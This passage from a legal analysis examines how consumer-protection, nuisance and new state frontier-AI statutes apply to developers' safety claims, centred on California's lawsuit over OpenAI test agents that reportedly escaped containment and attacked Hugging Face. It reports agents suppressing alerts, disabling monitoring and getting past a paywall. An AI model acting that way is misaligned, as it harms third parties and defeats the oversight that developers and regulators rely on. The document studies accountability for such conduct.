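The main federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead them. A practice can be unfair without any false statement if it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Unlike deception, unfairness therefore involves much the same comparison of harm and cost as negligence.

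In 2024 the FTC used section 5 against Evolv, which sells AI-based weapon scanners to schools and stadiums. The agency alleged that Evolv had exaggerated what the scanners could detect, and that one of them had missed a seven-inch knife before a stabbing at a school. Evolv settled and agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC did not have to prove that Evolv had designed the scanners badly.

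Only the FTC can sue under section 5, and it usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), it has had more trouble getting refunds for consumers. Its main remedy is an order to stop, which carries heavy penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 privacy order. If an AI developer settled with the FTC over a false safety claim, most of its financial risk would come from making another one.

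Every state has a similar statute, and many let injured consumers sue for damages. Under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody intended to deceive. The attorney general and some local prosecutors can sue without showing that anyone lost money. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, and those who allege deception generally must also prove reliance.

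A private plaintiff who wins under the UCL can get an injunction and restitution, but no damages. Restitution means giving back what the defendant took. Hugging Face paid its own staff and contractors for the clean-up, so OpenAI has nothing of Hugging Face's to give back. To recover those costs, Hugging Face would need a claim such as negligence.

### Which safety statements can be false?

Courts ignore puffery, which is boasting too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. They take factual claims much more seriously, and promises and hopes fall somewhere between the two. Here is how a court might treat four sentences in a safety framework:

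| Sentence | When it would be deceptive |
|---|---|
| "Safety is central to everything we do." | Almost never, because it is puffery |
| "We aim to monitor every agent under test." | If the developer had no real plan to do so |
| "By June we will monitor every agent under test." | If the developer never meant to, or left the sentence on its website after June without doing it |
| "We monitor every agent under test." | If the developer leaves some agents unmonitored |

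A developer that wrote the last sentence could be liable even if it had taken reasonable care. If an unforeseeable software fault left a tenth of its agents unmonitored for a month, the developer might not have been negligent, but it would have told the public something untrue. A developer that had no monitoring, and never claimed or implied that it did, could well be negligent, but it wouldn't have deceived anyone about monitoring.

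The June promise is harder to judge. A company that makes a promise honestly and later breaks it has not lied, and a court may treat the failure as bad planning if the promise was only about the future. But a company that leaves a policy on its website is also telling readers what it does now. The FTC has long brought cases on this basis against companies that ignored their own privacy policies.

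Developers may also argue that a safety framework contributes to public debate and therefore deserves more free-speech protection than an advertisement. Nike made a similar argument when it was sued over press releases and letters to universities that defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that Nike could face a UCL claim if the statements were false, because it had made factual claims about its own operations to help sell its products. The parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were true.

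A framework that describes how a developer tests its models looks similar to Nike's letters, while a chief executive's essay about the future of AI looks more like debate. Marc Kasky, the activist who sued Nike, did not claim to have lost anything himself, so he could not bring the same case today. Similar claims against AI developers will mostly have to come from public officials.

### SolarWinds and its Security Statement

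The closest precedent involving a false claim about security practices comes from securities law, which protects investors. SolarWinds, a Texas software company, disclosed in December 2020 that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its network-management program. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for fraud. SolarWinds had claimed in a "Security Statement" on its website that it followed NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which predates NIST's AI framework, and used strong passwords and access controls.

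The SEC alleged that employees knew the reality was much worse. One of its examples was a server password, "solarwinds123", that an outside researcher had found exposed on the internet.

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed most of the SEC's case, but let the fraud claims over the Security Statement go ahead against both defendants. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds* explains that he found it plausible that the statement had misleadingly presented access controls and passwords as strong, because internal messages and presentations suggested otherwise. He dismissed the claims about vaguer statements in blog posts and podcasts because he considered those statements "corporate puffery". A judge can check a claim about password rules against the company's records, which is much harder to do with a general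 claim to take security seriously.

SolarWinds objected that it had written the Security Statement for customers. Engelmayer rejected that objection because investors could read the website too. AI developers should expect the same answer once they sell shares to the public. Anthropic has filed a registration statement, which a company needs for a public share sale, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes Anthropic's warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such a warning makes it harder for investors to complain later that they weren't told about the danger, but it would not excuse a false statement about a particular safeguard.

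The ruling is less useful for challenging a claim to follow NIST. Engelmayer's reasoning centred on access controls and passwords, and he never found that the NIST claim was false. A claim to follow NIST's AI framework would also be hard to prove false, because the framework lets each organisation choose its own risk tolerance. A developer with quite weak safeguards may therefore be telling the truth when it says it "follows NIST". A plaintiff can check a more specific claim, such as that the developer has a working way to shut down its agents.

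The SEC dropped the case before trial in November 2025, although the parties had told the court in July that they had a settlement in principle. McGuireWoods (2025) points out that the dismissal papers did not address what had changed. The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) says only that the agency was using its discretion and that its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

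The dismissal is permanent, so the SEC can't sue SolarWinds again over the same conduct. The case ended without anyone proving the Security Statement false. But the parties did not ask Engelmayer to withdraw his 2024 ruling, so lawyers can still cite it. Regardless of the dismissal, the ruling does not bind other courts, and Engelmayer had to assume that the SEC's factual allegations were true because the case was at an early stage.

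The dismissal may reflect enforcement choices more than the law. An agency may lose interest in a developer's misleading framework, especially after a change of government. Investors are less likely to, and they can bring their own securities claims. SolarWinds had already agreed in 2022 to pay $26 million to settle a shareholders' suit.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI applies deception law to how a developer tests its models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part, and Hugging Face's investigation indicated they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face said no other customer-facing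 models, datasets or applications were affected.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public. According to the complaint, the company repeatedly assured people that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and test environments secure enough to stop models from breaking out and causing damage.

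Bonta alleges that, in reality, OpenAI's experimental models lacked protections that its public models have, because the company deliberately left them out or removed them. He says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. He also alleges that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, names one of these policies, the Preparedness Framework. It reports an allegation that OpenAI lacked the continuous, robust monitoring that the framework calls for.

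In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also got into or attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information, and compromised some of OpenAI's own systems. He accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company said that since the attack it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said it was cooperating with Bonta's office. These steps may influence what a judge orders, but they don't affect whether an earlier statement was true.

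Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation.

The penalties would depend on what the judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If the judge counted each of a million Californians who had read a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $5 billion. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties under the UCL and a related advertising statute for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Hundreds of thousands of small violations made up that total. Judges also consider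 how serious the misconduct was and what the company can afford, so OpenAI is unlikely to face the maximum.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of states that want more information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. The Florida Attorney General's Office combined deceptive-practices and public-nuisance claims against OpenAI five months before Bonta did, though its case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users. Eight more states sued in October over the company's claims that ChatGPT was safe.

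No ruling in the California case had appeared by early December 2026. Defendants in the state's courts normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's full answer may not come until the middle of the month or later.

### What Bonta has to prove

Bonta must first find statements by OpenAI that are specific enough to be proved false. "Robust monitoring" and "secure" environments could be factual claims or puffery, depending on context. If OpenAI wrote only that it took monitoring seriously, it could rely on the part of the SolarWinds ruling that dealt with podcasts. If it wrote that staff or software watched every test continuously, Bonta could compare that claim with the company's records. He also says that OpenAI promised "constant oversight", but a judge will want to see the company's exact words, and that phrase comes from the complaint.

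The allegation about internal policies has a similar weakness, because a company can't deceive the public by breaking a rule the public has never seen. An unpublished rule may still help prove that a public statement was false, as SolarWinds' internal messages might have done. Suppose OpenAI told the public that it monitored its tests, but nobody had connected an alarm that its internal policy required. The unconnected alarm would be good evidence that the public statement was false, but breaking the policy would not be a second deception.

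The Preparedness Framework is public, so Bonta can use it more directly. OpenAI could still argue that the April 2025 version's requirement for safeguards during development did not apply, because the models under test had not reached "Critical" capability. The monitoring clause might also describe something OpenAI planned to build, in which case a judge would have to decide whether ordinary readers would have thought the monitoring was already in place.

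Bonta may find it easier to prove deception in OpenAI's disclosures after the attack. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI misled the public about the scale of the problem if it presented the 27 as a complete list, but the two figures may be compatible if it presented them as examples or counted only agents that had reached outside computers. OpenAI also said the incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face reported that five of its customers' datasets were accessed. Whether OpenAI's statement was misleading also depends on its wording, because the two companies may have been talking about different customers.

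A false statement also has to matter to the people who hear it. Few ChatGPT users choose a chatbot because of how its maker isolates experimental agents, so OpenAI could argue that a false claim about this would not affect their decisions. Bonta could reply that businesses care whether a supplier can control dangerous software, and that many people would hesitate to pay a company whose experiments might attack their hospital or bank. He doesn't have to produce a customer who read the framework, but he would need evidence closer to that to get restitution, because the court would have to connect the money OpenAI received to the deception.

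The nuisance claim avoids many of these disputes. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, and a defendant can create one without saying anything false. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments put anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against them.

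OpenAI could answer that it has already improved its test environments, so no danger remains for a court to remove. A company can fix or end a faulty experiment, while lead paint stays on a wall until somebody strips it. But Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. If OpenAI can't show that it has solved this problem, a judge may still think an order is necessary.

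### "Every major AI lab"

OpenAI complains that Bonta has singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This is a poor defence to the deception claim, because the court has to decide whether OpenAI told the truth about its own safeguards, and a rival's escaped agents are irrelevant to that question.

The US Supreme Court rejected a similar excuse in *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922). A manufacturer sold underwear under labels such as "Natural Wool" although some of it was only a tenth wool, and argued that such labels were common and that people in the trade understood them. Justice Brandeis replied that many consumers did not, and that honest competitors lost business because of the labels. If several AI developers described leaky test environments as secure, the public would be no better informed than if only one did.

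An industry-wide problem could affect how people understood OpenAI's assurances. If it was common knowledge that nobody could reliably contain the newest agents, a reasonable reader might have taken "secure" to mean "as secure as anyone can manage". But OpenAI would have to show that the public knew this before July, and the attack surprised a lot of people. The argument could also hurt OpenAI, because if every lab knew that the problem was unsolved, OpenAI presumably knew too and had less excuse for sounding confident.

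Industry practice is more relevant to the claims about danger, because both unfairness and nuisance can require a judge to weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. The rule on custom from *The T.J. Hooper* is a good guide here, even though it comes from negligence law. OpenAI's reply is weak evidence of custom, because it mentions no precautions that the labs share. Its argument would be stronger if it showed that its rivals tested comparable agents in comparable environments, with no more monitoring than it used. Bonta could then point to any rival that did more.

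Courts rarely accept the complaint that it is unfair to sue one company out of several. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), a car-parts maker argued that it would lose business if it had to obey an order before its competitors did. The Supreme Court held that the FTC could choose whom to pursue, and when, unless it clearly abused its discretion. That decision doesn't bind California's courts, but they also give prosecutors a lot of freedom. Bonta has an obvious reason for starting with OpenAI, since its agents carried out the best-known attack. OpenAI's complaint may carry more weight when the court decides the remedy, because an order that applied only to OpenAI could send customers and researchers to competitors with the same weaknesses.

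### A lawsuit against the whole industry

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued five leading developers at once, so they can't be accused of singling one out. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models and are not asking for money. Their list of incidents includes one in which an Anthropic model got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data, which lends some support to OpenAI's claim that other labs have similar problems.

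Both lawsuits rely on the UCL, but Bonta accuses OpenAI of falsely reassuring people, while the nonprofits quote the companies' warnings and accept them as true. They cite an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper that mentions harms capable of permanently destroying humanity. They argue that a company that gives such warnings and keeps building is knowingly endangering the public.

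A developer that publicly admits it can't fully control its agents is hard to accuse of deception, but the admission is also evidence that it knew of the danger, which helps a plaintiff who claims that the business itself is unfair. Swenson reports that the nonprofits base their UCL claim on danger to public health and interference with the use of property such as computers. Those grounds are close to California's definition of a nuisance.

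As private plaintiffs, the nonprofits must first show that they lost money or property. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with threats from AI. The California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The time has to serve a mission the organisation already had, and time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. A group that had long worked on children's online safety, for instance, might have to explain why it would not have done the same work anyway.

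Even if the nonprofits get past that issue, the rule on custom gives them only limited help. The five developers can't win merely by showing that they all behave alike. But the missing precaution in *The T.J. Hooper* was a cheap radio, which the tugs could have carried while still towing coal. The nonprofits say that no reliable method of control exists, which leaves stopping as the only precaution. OpenAI reportedly paused training of its most capable models for six days in autumn 2026, so a short stop is possible. An indefinite stop by all five companies would cost far more, and the judge would have to weigh that cost against risks that experts estimate very differently.

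California judges can also decline to decide a UCL case that would draw them into complex economic policy better left to legislators or regulators. An appeal court did so in *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a dispute over how a health insurer shared financial risk with doctors. Whether the United States should go on building frontier AI is a far bigger policy question. A judge would have much less to decide in the deception claim. If Bonta proves that OpenAI misdescribed its monitoring, the court can order the company to correct the description or build the monitoring it described.

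## What changes when a statute orders developers to follow their own frameworks?

In California, a large AI developer now breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own safety framework. Only the state can seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. Someone who sues the developer for negligence can probably show the jury the violation, but a court may well refuse to treat it as automatic proof of carelessness, partly because each developer writes different rules for itself.

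### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework, put it into practice and comply with it.

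SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company, but it lets the developer decide how to handle each one. For example, the developer must describe how it "approaches" using third parties to assess risk, but a developer that explained why it rarely uses them would apparently have covered the topic.

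A developer must describe its approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but it doesn't have to adopt NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. If it promises in its framework to take a step that NIST recommends, the state can enforce that promise, so a voluntary standard can bind one company without binding rivals that haven't made the same promise.

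The legislature also found that the major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice". A plaintiff could quote that finding against a developer that had none. It would help prove that having a framework is customary, but not what a framework should contain.

The framework has to address only catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

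SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, this rule lets a developer drop a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the change at the end of the month. Leaving the old text online in the meantime would be risky, because the law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework.

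That ban has an exception for statements that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. The exception doesn't extend to the duty to comply. A developer that honestly misreads its own framework may avoid a penalty for saying that it complied but still owe one for not complying.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which depend on how serious the violation was. The penalty for one violation cannot exceed 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for the heavier duties. Outsiders rarely know that a developer has skipped an internal safeguard, so SB 53 protects employees who manage the most serious risks if they report violations to the attorney general.

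### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have copied most of California's statute, including its definition of catastrophic risk and its size thresholds. The main differences are in timing, penalties and audits.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
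| Duty to follow own framework | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the first version imposed broad duties without enough detail. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations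 and require further reports. A vague framework may therefore be less likely to satisfy the law in New York than in California.

Illinois is the first of the three to require audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must describe any material departure from the statute's framework requirements and the reasons for it. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the audit report and keeps the full version for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

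An audit report could be very useful in a negligence case because it might contain an independent expert's account, written before anyone was hurt, of how the developer broke its own rules. A plaintiff could ask the court to order disclosure of the full version. But the auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework and the other requirements, not whether the framework was good enough, so a clean report on a weak framework would prove little about reasonable care.

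Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as effectively a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states.

The European Union's AI Act has required companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commit to writing a safety framework, following it and sending it to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

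### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, it passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking evaluations. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model deserved a "High" rating for cybersecurity, but applied the rating as a precaution.

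The Midas Project, a watchdog, argued that the rating triggered a further clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It read the clause as requiring safeguards against misalignment before any large-scale internal use of a model rated "High" for hacking. These safeguards would catch a model that was deceiving its developers, hiding its abilities or sabotaging their work, and the Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the April 2025 framework, had read the clause the same way but added the word "probably".

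OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when "High" hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. In the system card, it admitted that the existing wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that a "High" rating alone was enough to require them. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in later versions.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence was mixed. The company had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the security firm Irregular reported that the model solved none of the challenges in its multi-stage attack benchmark. OpenAI told Nolan that its internal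 experts had also concluded that the model lacked the necessary autonomy.

OpenAI was more cautious about hacking than about autonomy. It couldn't rule out that the model had "High" hacking ability, so it assumed that it did. It couldn't reliably measure autonomy either, but assumed that the model fell short. A developer might have good reasons for this difference, but OpenAI would need to explain them to a jury deciding whether it had been careful.

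If the clause applied, OpenAI would have struggled to show that it had complied. It had been monitoring internal use for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. The dispute therefore depends almost entirely on what the clause meant.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or ruling over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. The argument resumed after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, as saying that those models clearly had long-range autonomy. If so, OpenAI needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

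Several experts also told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached the "Critical" level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed but acknowledged that OpenAI could dispute this. One version of the threshold requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear whether the flaws in the July attack were serious enough. OpenAI didn't answer the question directly but said a review was under way.

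Nolan describes the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment, which overlooks SB 53's duty to comply. But OpenAI has also published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets its threshold for severe risk at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, much as SB 53 does. A court might first have to decide whether the statute requires OpenAI to follow the Preparedness Framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, or both.

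### Who should interpret a rule that its subject wrote?

If the developer's intended meaning were decisive, the duty to comply would be weak, because a company could claim afterwards that it had meant something less strict. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. They give government agencies more room to interpret their own regulations, but the US Supreme Court held in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) that a judge should defer only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the agency's reading is reasonable, considered and not adopted merely for a lawsuit. A private company has a weaker claim to deference than an agency, because it may save money by choosing the looser reading.

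A better test would be what an informed reader would have understood when the developer published the framework. This test would suit a statute whose stated aim is transparency and which tells courts to interpret it liberally. The developer can also correct an unclear clause more easily than anyone else. OpenAI could have published a clearer framework, with a justification, before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who didn't find the wording ambiguous, criticised the company for not doing so.

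OpenAI could object that the state shouldn't penalise a company for breaking an unclear rule. That is usually a good argument, since people need fair notice of what the law forbids, but it is less convincing when the company wrote the rule itself. A judge could still reduce the penalty because of the ambiguity. OpenAI also disclosed how it interpreted the rule when it launched the model, which would help it defend against an accusation of deception.

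A regulator could settle some of these questions before a developer releases a model. Federal pipeline rules also require each operator to write its own safety manual and follow it, but the regulator can order changes to inadequate procedures. SB 53 gives no California agency that power. The attorney general can only argue after the release that the developer broke its framework, and a judge may have to interpret a technical clause without help from an agency.

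### Can an injured person use the violation to prove negligence?

Such a statute would affect negligence suits most directly through negligence per se. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man had died in a collision while driving a buggy at night without the lights that a statute required. New York's highest court held that leaving them off without an excuse was negligence in itself, not merely evidence of it. The usual reasoning is that the legislature has already decided what precaution a reasonable person would take, so the jury doesn't have to. The violation must still have caused the harm.

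Under section 14 of the Restatement (Third), the statute must also be designed to prevent the type of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner ignored a rule requiring pens for animals on board, and the plaintiff's sheep were washed into the sea. Pens would have saved them, but the plaintiff lost because the rule was meant to stop the spread of disease.

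Under the Restatement, a violation of a statute is excused if, for example, the defendant tried with reasonable care to comply, didn't know and had no reason to know the facts that made the statute apply, or would have created more danger by complying. The last excuse might apply if a developer switched off a monitoring system that its framework requires because hackers were using the system to steal data. Confusion about what a statute requires can also be an excuse if the government presented the requirements confusingly, but a developer could hardly use that excuse for confusion about a framework it wrote itself.

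States also differ in how much a statutory violation counts toward proving negligence. Under California's Evidence Code, a violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it acted as a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done. New York generally treats an unexcused violation of a state statute as negligence. In Illinois, violating a safety statute is usually only evidence of negligence. A developer that breaks the same clause of its framework could therefore face different jury instructions in each state, even though the three statutes are nearly identical.

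Suppose Hugging Face proved that OpenAI had broken a monitoring clause in its framework. OpenAI would argue that SB 53 is meant to prevent disasters with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, and that this attack was far smaller. Hugging Face could reply that the statute expressly covers unsupervised cyberattacks, and that the size of an accident is different from its type. For example, a speed limit meant to prevent deaths also protects someone who only breaks a leg.

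OpenAI seems to have the better argument, because the risk that the framework must manage is defined partly by the size of the harm. Someone physically injured by an escaped agent would have a stronger case than Hugging Face, since SB 53 treats a loss of control that injures even one person as a critical safety incident. A developer would still argue that the legislature wanted disclosure and left the duty of care to other laws. The statute's findings support both sides, since they give transparency as the aim but add that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

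Only the attorney general can recover penalties under SB 53, and New York and Illinois state that nothing in their statutes creates a private right of action. This lack of a private right to damages is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a plaintiff who relies on negligence per se is suing for negligence and using the statute to prove one element of the claim. A California appeal court distinguished this use of a statute from a private right of action in *Sierra-Bay Federal Land Bank Association v. Superior Court* (1991).

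All three statutes also have a savings clause, which preserves rights and remedies under existing law. Ordinary negligence claims clearly survive. A plaintiff could argue that negligence per se survives too, because it is part of existing law. Courts in New York and Illinois might answer that their legislatures didn't want private lawsuits to depend on these duties at all.

The hardest objection to treating a violation as proof of negligence is that each developer has a different rule. Suppose two developers' agents escape and each destroys $3 million of hospital equipment. Developer A promised in its framework to monitor every internal agent live, but it monitors only nine in ten, and the one that escaped was unmonitored. Developer B promised only to consider monitoring case by case, and it considered it but monitors none. A has violated SB 53 and B probably hasn't. If the violation settled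 the question of negligence, the jury would have to find A negligent and could still excuse B, although A took more care.

Negligence per se makes sense when a legislature has chosen one precaution for everyone, such as lights on a buggy. SB 53 lets each company choose its own precautions, so a court would have good reason to treat a violation only as evidence of negligence, as the Massachusetts court did with the trucking company's missing alarm. California's rebuttable presumption could be a compromise, because A could try to show that monitoring nine agents in ten was a reasonable attempt to comply.

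Even if a framework serves only as evidence, a developer's violation of it may count for more than it did before these statutes. A developer can't easily tell a jury that a clause was only an aspiration if the law required the developer to follow it. The effect could be largest in New York, where courts exclude internal rules that demand more than the law does. From January 2027, a plaintiff there can argue that a framework no longer demands more than the law, because the RAISE Act requires the developer to follow it. The developer would answer that the Act creates a duty to the state, not to the plaintiff. No court appears to have decided the question.

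### An escape that California's disclosure rules missed

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, though it had not supported the bill until the governor signed it. OpenAI had disclosed the July attack voluntarily. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside the statute's disclosure and enforcement rules.

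The definition of a critical safety incident explains most of the gap. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk has to meet the much higher threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Nobody reported deaths, injuries or damage on that scale at Hugging Face.

A developer must also report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The agents broke out through a software flaw, which may not count as deceiving OpenAI. The requirement seems a better fit for the agents that OpenAI later said had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring inside the company.

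Politico's point about enforcement is less convincing. SB 53 requires a framework to cover the risks of internal use, including models that get around oversight, and the attorney general can seek penalties if a developer doesn't comply. An escape may therefore violate the statute even if the developer has no duty to report it. But without a report, the attorney general may never learn of the escape.

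OpenAI proposed extending SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. They would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models couldn't bypass the developer's own controls. OpenAI has since reported that it monitors all agentic uses of Astra, a later model, including in training and evaluation, and that its monitors can trigger a security response to interrupt dangerous activity.

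The proposed definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack but may be too narrow. It might not cover an agent that wiped a hospital's servers without exposing any records, or one that took over a stranger's computers to use their processing power. A duty to report any unauthorised access to outside systems would be simpler and cover both cases.

OpenAI made the request with only days left in the legislative session, and no such amendment appears to have become law by early December 2026. Other states have had to rely on more general statutes. The coalition of attorneys general that demanded information from OpenAI after the attack cited consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General.

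### Could federal law displace these statutes?

Congress could displace the state statutes, but it doesn't appear to have done so, and in August 2026 The Next Web described it as deadlocked. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, so the agencies would need a court to find that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or with valid federal law.

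The state statutes defer to federal requirements in some cases. California and New York can let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois can accept federal compliance for more of its statute, but only if the federal system also requires independent audits. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, which could matter for companies that supply models to the military.

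If Congress displaced the duty to follow a framework, the effect on negligence cases would depend on how it worded the law. A statute that barred only state regulation of frontier models might leave ordinary negligence claims alone. A plaintiff could still use a developer's failure to follow its framework as evidence, like the manual in the Wal-Mart case. If the statute also barred state tort claims, injured people would have no tort claim unless Congress created a federal one.

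## When does compliance with a standard or framework protect a developer from liability?

Compliance protects a developer from liability only where a legislature has provided for it. No state appears to have protected frontier developers from lawsuits by people their models injure. Texas's AI statute protects companies that follow NIST's framework, but only when the state sues. Illinois considered a bill that would have gone much further, and OpenAI supported it for a while.

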